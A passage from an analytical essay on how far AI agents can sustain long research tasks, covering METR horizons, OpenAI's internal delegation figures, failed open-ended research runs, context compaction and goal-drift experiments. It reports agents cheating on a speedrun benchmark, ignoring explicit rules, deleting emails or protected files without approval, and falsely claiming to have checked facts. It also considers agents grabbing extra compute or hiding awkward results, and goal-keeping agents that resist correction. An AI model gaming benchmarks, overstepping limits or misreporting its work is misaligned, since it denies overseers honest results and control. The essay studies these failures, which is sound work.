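| Total | 31 | 32 |

The drop from 12 to 2 is METR's main numerical evidence that models had become better at adapting to mistakes. In one of its examples, a debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first put code in the wrong place and then produced duplicates as it tried to edit the file, but it eventually dropped that approach and rewrote the file from scratch.

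Other improvements had nothing to do with recovery. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed that year, while o1-preview interpreted the question correctly. GPT-3 often could not issue a command in the right format. An agent that no longer makes such mistakes will have a longer horizon even if it is no more persistent.

The table's rows are hard to compare directly because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, half of o1's failures involved stopping too soon, often by submitting an answer without checking it. On Soares's view, we should expect this from a system that does not yet want much. But the category "abandoned the task too early" includes failing to notice that the work was unfinished as well as giving up, and only giving up shows a lack of persistence.

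METR also suggested that growth since 2024 might be faster because developers were using reinforcement learning on task outcomes to make models "more agentic", by which it meant only that they could take many actions in sequence towards completing a task. Under that definition, longer horizons and greater agency are nearly the same thing, and neither shows who chooses the goal.

### Whether recovery is reliability or agency

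People who hold the third view can treat recovery from errors as another source of reliability. Li and colleagues count a coding agent's cycle of editing, testing and retrying as a single unit, which is either right or wrong at the end. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its edits right the first time, then notices and repairs nine out of ten of the rest. Its accuracy per unit rises to 99%, and the number of units in a row that it has a 50% chance of getting right rises from about 7 to 69. The same formula gives both numbers without referring to a goal.

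Some recovery does not need a model. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published reinforcement learning result, with a person checking in once a day. The supervising model lost its working memory 47 times and resumed from files each time. If one of its sessions failed, a watchdog program restarted it from the last saved state, as an ordinary computer can do after a power cut.

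The opposite view starts from what Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with its file. The model gave up its method but kept its aim, so something in the agent or its instructions had to represent the aim separately from the method. This is what Soares means by returning to a target. Revising its own subgoal is also part of strategic agency as defined at the start, though the agent did this only within one small job and had nobody's reactions to anticipate.

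The Salesforce project also needed this kind of recovery. Three sessions had ended without a diagnosis, and training still took 958 seconds per step. The supervising model then wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker new directions every half hour until the time fell to 180 seconds. Nijkamp and colleagues emphasise that the software around the model is what lets their agent work for long periods, but a watchdog program could not have written the hypotheses.

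Both answers are right about some recoveries. Retrying a failed step or restarting from a saved file lets an agent finish longer tasks without loosening its other limits. Finding a different route also lets it finish longer tasks, but it uses the agent's freedom to choose means, which designers of narrow assistants may want to keep limited. The agent doesn't need a standing goal for either kind of recovery.

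A researcher could estimate how much greater agency and fewer errors each contribute to an agent's horizon by running it on the same long tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent would be free to change its approach. In the other, it would follow a plan written by a person and could only retry or undo steps. If its horizon were only slightly shorter under the plan, fewer errors would explain most of that agent's success. If its horizon were much shorter, much of it would depend on the agent deciding for itself what to do next.

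## Whether the growth holds for research that lacks quick feedback

Nearly all the evidence behind the three views comes from tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Much research has no such check. Lee points out that in real workplaces it can be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. A large training run can take weeks to show whether an idea helped, and a researcher may need years to find out that the question was a poor one.

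Developers improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. The method is therefore hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to MIT Technology Review's account in Newsroom America. If models improve only where scores are available, an assistant might program for weeks without help and still rely on people to decide what it should program. Its lack of judgment would keep it narrow, whatever aims it had picked up in training. Some people expect the improvement on scored tasks to carry over to the rest of research, so they don't think this limit will last.

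### RE-Bench, where every problem has a score

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems. The problems in METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* include speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), using small experiments to predict how best to train a larger model, and building a scaffold that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. Each problem comes with a starting solution, a reference solution and a scoring function, so an agent or a person can keep improving a score instead of only passing or failing.

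When the agents and the human experts each had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 2024 agents tried things very quickly but gained much less from extra time than people did, even though most of the problems let them check their score along the way.

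That gap has since narrowed. METR's time-horizon suite includes five of the RE-Bench problems, and Claude Opus 4.6's results on them considerably lengthened its measured horizon. On at least some of these problems, people probably no longer have the lead they had at eight hours.

Agents can handle even longer software tasks when the specification is clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software-engineering tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, agents have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code written in C into instructions a computer can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Such jobs suit agents unusually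 well, because decades of existing C programs show what a correct compiler should do, and an agent can repeatedly test its own compiler against them.

### What a one percent improvement costs

In July 2026 METR tried a different measure, which compares how much progress agents and people make for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that an agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one. The budget covers human labour, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI.

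METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. To estimate the cost of this work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each one percent gain in speed.

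If A(x) is the percentage gain an agent makes after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the positive value of x at which

A(x) = x / 2,500

METR started six models from the record of March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0, which means an agent never makes a real gain, to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

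METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. Even if people need $5,000 for each percent, the gain from Opus 4.8 would be worth only $7,500 of human work, less than the agent's full budget. METR valued the total human effort behind the contest at about $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small on either assumption.

This result suggests that quick feedback is not enough to keep agents making progress. A complete training run in the contest takes less than two minutes, which is about as quick as feedback in machine learning gets, yet the agents soon stopped improving the program. Many people had already improved it before the agents started, so most of the easy gains were gone. The human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. To make further progress at that stage, a researcher needs a supply of new ideas and some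 sense of which ones deserve a day's work, which a fast score does not provide.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He called one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 the "coolest one", but saw most of the others as adjustments to existing settings. Models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

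Stronger models than these already existed when the study came out. The Decoder points to Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. An agent that is much better at exploring an unfamiliar game might also be better at exploring training methods, but nobody has shown this on the speedrun.

### Tasks that need a human judge

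For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is part of alignment research. The designer has to decide which ability matters, work out how a model could pass without having it, and produce something that colleagues would want to run. OpenAI's 2022 proposal counted on assistants to suggest experiments of this kind. METR's researchers might also reject many proposals from people, and without knowing that rate, we can't tell from the models' score of zero how far behind they are. The score also can't show improvement below the standard that METR's staff require, so the next two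 generations of models could improve steadily and still score zero.

Reading and scoring a philosophical argument need not take long, so task length doesn't explain why models fell short. Evaluation was also supposed to be the easier half of research. If people come to rely on AI to review other AI, as Christiano expects, a model that is worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones would be a weak reviewer of theoretical alignment research, where arguments are often all there is to check.

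Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models now improve at nearly twice their earlier pace, based on an index of tasks that are easy to verify. That pace may not hold for research that lacks quick feedback.

### What happens to tasks at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

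We can roughly convert these figures into a task horizon by placing each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve like METR's through the two points. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The October horizon is far below the working week reported for the newest models on METR's tasks, but growth is only a little slower than METR's. The curve rests on only two points, and the March horizon lies well below the range they cover.

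Success varies greatly with the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others from OpenAI's introduction to its report.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
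| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

The speed of feedback doesn't explain this order. Agents did worst on serving code, which a programmer can usually run and time within minutes. Knowledge of OpenAI's large internal systems may matter more for that work. Monitoring a training run takes a person hours mainly when the run itself takes hours, so a long monitoring task may be no harder than a short one.

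Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure-building tasks, TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar also reports that the agents remain weak at research judgment and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

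#### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI described its basic method in a September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. It used an AI agent to classify how tasks turned out, and measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded every task whose outcome remained uncertain. For the November report, OpenAI updated the method and separated out unaided successes. This distinction matters because people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

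Leaving out uncertain outcomes is reasonable, but it biases the sample towards work that can be checked. If an agent finds a bug, the record shows whether the program ran afterwards. If it recommends dropping a line of research, there may be no clear outcome for months, so the task is left out of the statistics. A classifier can also miss the kind of hidden mistake that TechRadar mentions. So even these records from real work mostly describe research with reasonably quick feedback.

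OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and never improve. If researchers raise the share of monitoring from one task in five to three in five, overall success still climbs from 36% to 57%. Something like this may have happened. Technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in the table at which agents now do best, were among the uses that grew most between January and August, by OpenAI's count of the text its agents produced.

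Delegation could also distort the figures in the opposite direction. Researchers who trust agents more will give them harder problems, and those who can start several at once have less reason to save them for tasks they are likely to finish. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously at peak times. Harder and more speculative tasks would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could find out which effect is larger by testing each new model on the same sample of old tasks.

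#### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives their answers for two models. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) credited people with every central idea, though models had helped implement them.

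OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as the November report. The pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas for this model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for either model.

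These are recollections from a small group, and people may tend to remember ideas as their own. Still, the difference between the two models is the best sign so far that agents are starting to help choose what to try, and it appeared within about two and a half months. It appeared in only one area, and safety work, which is closest to what a narrow alignment assistant would do, showed no such change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people have to review closely before scaling it up.

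### The case that real horizons last minutes

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, draws a far more sceptical conclusion than OpenAI does from much the same data. Naam puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates based on METR's horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times longer. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

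The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam raised OpenAI's number because some of the agents' failures happen when a researcher sets an ambiguous or impossible task, or when a tool breaks. He says other reasonable adjustments would change the result but not his overall conclusions.

Much of the gap may arise because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who can need up to ten times as long as specialists who know the project. OpenAI's estimates are presumably closer to the time its own researchers would take. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold, which could easily come from vague instructions, unfamiliar internal software and the lack of an automatic test. Naam acknowledges both the factor of ten and that the forecasters at AI 2027 had foreseen such a gap, but replies that the gaps he found are larger.

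The 80% threshold also makes agents look weaker at long work than they are. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, about eight times Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's curves show success falling just as gradually as tasks get longer. An agent can therefore fail one in five jobs that would take a person 15 minutes and still finish nearly half of those that would take two to four hours. The 80% threshold is if anything too low for someone who wants to delegate without checking, but it misses most of the successes that matter to someone asking whether agents can sustain several hours of research at all.

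A constant gap would not matter for long, because a 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam therefore relies heavily on a second claim, that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have been delegating harder work as it went on. But if the slower growth continues, it would be strong evidence that improvement on scored tasks only partly carries over to research.

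The evidence from METR's staff member and from Naam is less contradictory than it looks. An agent can write a compiler that would take a person months and then misunderstand a colleague's request for a 20-minute task. The compiler has a full specification, but the request depends on what the colleague was thinking about that morning, so neither months nor 20 minutes can serve as the single time horizon of a research agent.

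### Two papers that the experts rejected

The OpenAI tasks in these statistics last at most eight hours, and people chose each one. In an experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole research question and several days to answer it.

In one experiment, the researchers behind two AI papers that had not yet been published wrote down their main research questions. Agents then received the questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days. They could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

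The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents started with good ideas, including some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they quickly dropped those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that.

Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours left before the deadline, although they could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the money. Their own AI reviews included many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text and continuing in the same unpromising direction.

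Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two research questions are also too few to estimate a success rate. The logs are better evidence than the reviewers' verdicts because they show how the work went wrong, and most of the problems they reveal, such as stopping early with half the budget left, don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

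These findings fit Soares's claim that weakness at long tasks and a lack of wanting are the same fact. The agents that could not do open-ended research also gave up their targets at the first poor result and did not return to them. On the third view, the agents lacked the expertise to know when a bad result discredits the data rather than the idea. The logs fit both explanations. Researchers could tell the two apart if a later model learned to judge results well but still abandoned difficult aims, or if it kept stubbornly to its aims without judging results any better.

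### Which parts of research have lengthened

In its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Horizons have clearly lengthened for building, at least where a specification exists. Agents have written compilers, which takes people months, though they succeed much less often inside a company's own software. Horizons for running experiments have lengthened unevenly, since agents can watch a training run far more reliably than they can start one. Analysis and communication also look strong in OpenAI's figures, but people usually decide beforehand what to analyse and report.

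Decision-making in research has hardly changed. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text its agents produced, even though every category of use grew. The evidence on research design is less clear. METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models proposed, but some of OpenAI's pretraining researchers now credit Codex with ideas they used.

For now, a scientist who directs an agent supplies most of the judgment about what is worth doing. This keeps the assistant narrow in the sense that it depends on her, but it doesn't keep the assistant within the limits she sets. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be, and the agents ignored them. The speedrun models tried to fake a faster time while they were still making only small changes to the settings. Agents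 can break instructions without being able to choose a good research question, so a plan that relies on poor judgment to keep assistants narrow would also need a way to make them follow instructions.

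## What a research task of several days demands of an agent

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had six days to work on a whole research question, and they fell short in several ways at once. A smaller project makes it easier to see which abilities the work needs and when. The example below is invented, but machine learning researchers regularly run into everything in it.

A scientist has a fine-tuning method (a way of further training a finished model) that makes models flatter their users less. It works on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but has almost no effect on one with 70 billion. At nine on Monday morning, she gives an agent until nine on Thursday to find out why the method fails on larger models and to test a fix. The agent may use 400 GPU-hours on a shared cluster (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor).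 It may not train on the test questions or stop anyone else's jobs. She will check in once a day.

### Local and strategic versions of the four abilities

The project needs all four of the abilities in dispute, but each of them has a modest version and an ambitious one.

| Ability | Local version | Strategic version |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a goal | Reread the instructions and return to the question | Decide that the question is wrong and replace it |
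| Planning | Order the steps sensibly within the budget | Secure more computing time |
| Recovering from errors | Retry a crashed job or fix a bug | Give up a line of work and find a better one |
| Monitoring oneself | Check a result against a baseline | Anticipate a reviewer's reaction and change the work beforehand |

The agent in the local versions compares its work with a standard of success that someone has already set. In the strategic versions, it changes the aim or the resources, or acts on a prediction about other people.

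### From Monday to Thursday

On Monday the agent reads the code and plans to reproduce the failure, list possible explanations, test them and then try a fix. Any methods course teaches that order, so local planning is enough. The agent fine-tunes the small and large models on the same data and compares each with its version from before fine-tuning, which is a local check against a baseline.

At nine in the evening, the run on the large model crashes because it needs more memory than the machines have. The agent halves the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update) and starts again. This local recovery works, but the small and large runs now differ in batch size as well as model size. Tuesday's comparisons will be misleading unless the agent repeats the small runs with the new batch size. Another local check is enough to catch this, but no error message will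 prompt the agent to make it.

On Tuesday the agent tests whether the large model needs bigger updates or more data, and neither helps. It then tries the method on other models. The method fails on a newer 8-billion-parameter model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning, and works on an older 70-billion-parameter model that has had little. Size was probably never the cause, so the scientist's question rests on a mistake. An agent that could only reread its instructions would spend the night looking for an effect of size. Keeping the goal at a strategic level requires someone to redefine the question.

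By Tuesday evening, the agent has 120 GPU-hours left. A thorough test would compare the old method with the fix on two large models, three times each, which would take 12 runs of 24 GPU-hours, or 288 in all. An agent capable of strategic planning might try to secure more computing time. Local planning can still produce something useful, because the same 12 runs on 8-billion-parameter models take only 4 GPU-hours each. They would use 48 GPU-hours and leave enough for three runs on a large model. Whether that is good enough depends on what the scientist wants the result for, which she didn't explain in her instructions.

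On Wednesday, the fix reduces flattery more than the old method did. But the fixed version also trained for twice as long, and a reviewer would ask whether the extra training alone explains the improvement. If the laboratory has a checklist that includes equal training time, a local check catches the problem. Otherwise, the agent has to anticipate the objection. An agent could also misuse this skill to work out which awkward result to leave out.

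The local versions are enough for nearly all of the 72 hours. The strategic versions matter at perhaps three moments, and a person who knew the project could make the decision within minutes each time.

### Who supplies each ability

A language model, the scaffold around it or a person can supply any of these abilities. In the ten-day Salesforce project, for example, the records show that a person set the goal and the scaffold kept it in files. A clock activated the supervising model 211 times. Each time, the model read the state of the project, decided what to do and wrote the new state back. The software would not let the session end until the model had done so. More than 400 other sessions carried out the work.

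Some of the most valuable monitoring came from sessions that had no memory of the earlier conversation. Nijkamp and colleagues used these sessions to review the plans and evidence 30 times, and the reviews produced seven critical findings. One review found that a model could satisfy the checking program without solving the task. Another found that a planned stopping rule would have compared one run with a temporary dip in another. A good human referee might have raised the same objections. A scaffold can therefore supply some strategic monitoring by running a model again without the earlier conversation.

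The system still referred 25 questions to the person in ten days, and nine decisions were reserved for the person. At that rate, the three-day project would produce seven or eight questions and about three reserved decisions. Nijkamp and colleagues present their campaign as proof that such a system can exist, but it was only one project. The agent was reproducing a published result, so it never had to judge whether it was working on the right question.

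*The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), reports that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. It lists as an open problem how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

People can also supply an ability in advance by writing it into the agent's instructions. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes ended its turn after only submitting a job, or mistook queued jobs for running ones. The researchers could fix each fault only after it appeared, and they almost always did so by editing the instructions. Instructions for strategic recovery were harder to write. After its first bold experiment failed, the agent ran only cautious ones, and it would not have changed course without outside prompting.

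Relying on a person causes delays. If the scientist checks in once a day, a decision that comes up at a random moment waits 12 hours on average. Three such decisions in a row would take up half of the project, unless the agent had other useful work to do in the meantime. This delay is a strong practical reason to let the agent decide for itself, even if its decisions are somewhat worse than hers.

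### How a scaffold carries a goal

A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and three days of logs can far exceed it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction. Well before the window is full, the scaffold pauses the agent and has a model summarise the work so far. The summary replaces the old text, and the agent resumes. Some scaffolds also give parts of the work to subagents, which work in their own contexts and return short results. Anything needed after a session ends goes into a file.

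Agents retain goals through compaction better than they retain rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forced compaction at different points during long software and research tasks. Starting compaction earlier made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could reread their own files. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when compaction came early.

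One of the benchmarks asks agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting something derived from the original. Although the models had instructions to preserve constraints, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Once a summary omitted a rule, nothing restored it in the next one.

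Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. The summaries omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the three-day project, the summaries would probably still include the question about flattery on Thursday, but they would be much more likely to omit the rule about other people's jobs.

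*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which the summary omits a user's condition on how to handle some emails. It describes the task only as deleting promotional and spam messages, and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. In the paper's sample of natural coding sessions, at most 28.6% of such conditions survived. That is far worse than Salle and colleagues' result, probably in part because the two studies used different models and counted different things as conditions.

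Agents can break a rule without having lost it. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the paper on Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, names compaction as one reason those agents failed to use their instructions. One precaution is to keep the rules in a file that the scaffold loads at every start, as the Salesforce system did with the person's standing decisions.

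Developers are also starting to train models to write better summaries. *RECAP* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the reward comes only at the end of a run, so it is a poor measure of whether any one summary was good. If the reward measures only task success, such training also does little to make a model's summaries preserve a rule that never affected its score.

### Experiments on goal drift

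An agent can stray from its goal even while the instructions are still in front of it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave models the role of a fund manager in a simulated stock market, with either high profits or low emissions as the goal. News stories and messages from staff and investors favoured the opposite goal but never told the agent to switch. The drift score is

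drift = share invested according to the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Given a plain prompt, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the models that their assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

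In a second experiment, agents first pursued the other goal as a temporary means, then had to return to their main one. They drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. Some of this drift was inaction, such as failing to sell stocks that no longer fitted the main goal. Similarly, a research agent told to make training stable so that it can study flattery might still be working on stability on the last day.

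Newer models do much better under direct pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-market test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

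Each session after the first in a three-day project inherits the record of an earlier one, so Tuesday's agent could continue a mistake that Monday's agent made. The comparison with Menon and colleagues' study is inexact because they handed over complete transcripts from a weaker model, whereas a scaffold usually hands over a summary written by the same model. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that such drift is hard to catch in time because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable, and a check at the end finds it only after much of the work is done.

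Making agents better at holding a goal over long periods has safety drawbacks as well as benefits. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents have trouble holding a goal for that long, and that agents resistant to goal drift might also be harder to correct.

### Whether a goal kept in a file is the system's goal

A model might start every session with no memory of the scientist's question except a file that contains it. Arike and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as having goals when that helps predict its behaviour. By this standard, as in Soares's behaviourist sense, the goal belongs to the model, scaffold and file together.

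If the goal depends on the file, changing the file should change the goal. Menon and colleagues tried something close to this. After 15 steps with profit as the goal, they rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, but Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

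So a record of past actions can keep an agent pursuing a goal after its instructions have changed. This is weaker than a standing goal, because an agent that began a session without the record would presumably have nothing to continue, although Menon and colleagues did not test that. A scientist who wants to cancel a goal should still clear or correct the old notes as well as the instruction.

A file also protects against only one kind of forgetting. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the intention is present but the agent no longer connects it to its object. A file protects against commitment drift. With binding drift, an agent could read "reduce flattery" every morning while working on a score that had stopped measuring flattery.

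The scientist contributed one question and a few rules to the file, but by Wednesday it also contains a plan, a ranking of explanations and a list of rejected ideas, all written by the model. The model still has the main goal she assigned, but it chose most of the subgoals that direct its daily work. If she reads only the first line of the file, she won't know what the model is actually trying to do.

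### Where agents fail as tasks lengthen

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a collection of more than 700 tasks built to study how failures change with task length. The researchers made longer versions of the same tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet worked on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, producing over 3,100 records of complete runs. As tasks grew longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply at a length that differed by setting.

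A language model sorted the failures into seven types. On a test sample of 40, it agreed well with a human expert (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors, especially poor division into subtasks, and forgetting become the dominant failures as tasks get longer. Their totals support the conclusion about planning more clearly than the one about forgetting. Forgetting, limited memory and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of failures, and the other four types, which include planning errors, made up 72.5%.

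In the HORIZON paper, "forgetting" often means failing to attend to a rule that is still in the agent's context. In one example, an agent is told to leave sensitive system files alone and later deletes one. The paper predicts that stronger models alone won't solve such problems, but results from two older models can't establish that. HORIZON's tasks are also far shorter than three days of research. One of them, buying a pair of headphones online, can be done in eight actions.

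Newer agents still forget, but more selectively. In *ASIWorld* (2026), by Lin, Wang and colleagues, 14 agents with different models and the same scaffold spent seven hours in a shared survival game. They recovered from nearly every obvious problem. Every agent that ran out of food found more, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site. One agent based on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro found a site only after 468 rejections, so eventual recovery is weak evidence of good judgment.

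The agents did worse when no error message showed what was missing. Five agents completed all 37 pieces of a shelter, but two of them, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never fitted a lock to the door. The lock needed three units of material, and the instructions for it were on the same page as those for the shelter. Lin and colleagues suspect that the two agents thought they had finished when the counter reached 37 out of 37. Similarly, 12 of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and many entered dungeons without full armour.

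The batch size in the three-day project resembles the lock. The agent notices the crash and fixes it, but gets no signal that the small runs now need repeating. ASIWorld is weak evidence on how often this happens, because it reports a single run and only five finished shelters, but it shows that the problem can still occur with models from autumn 2026.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find where errors begin. In the larger of their two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In the three-day project, that would be about ten on Monday evening, an hour after the memory crash. Of all the errors, 42% were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have checked a fact.

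In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, they acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Even when an agent tried again or changed its plan, it never completely removed the error, usually because it changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, so the agent would have repeated the error after a restore.

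These figures must understate how often agents recover from early errors, because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failures and so left out runs that agents saved by noticing and repairing a mistake. Claude labelled the trajectories, and no human checked a sample for agreement. Most of the runs were also short, with medians of 9 and 33 steps in the two main groups. The study is better evidence about what goes wrong in a failed run than about how often agents fail.

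Checking is hardest when it requires scientific judgment. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents made many attempts and looked at pictures of their intermediate results, but their scores did not reliably improve. They could look at the wrong thing, miss a visible fault, or notice it and dismiss it. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, reports that some agents stop after planning and never run the experiment, while others keep launching experiments they don't need. Many research failures have little to do with crashes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) traces 45 patterns of failure to four root causes, only one of which is engineering.

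### What the four abilities add up to

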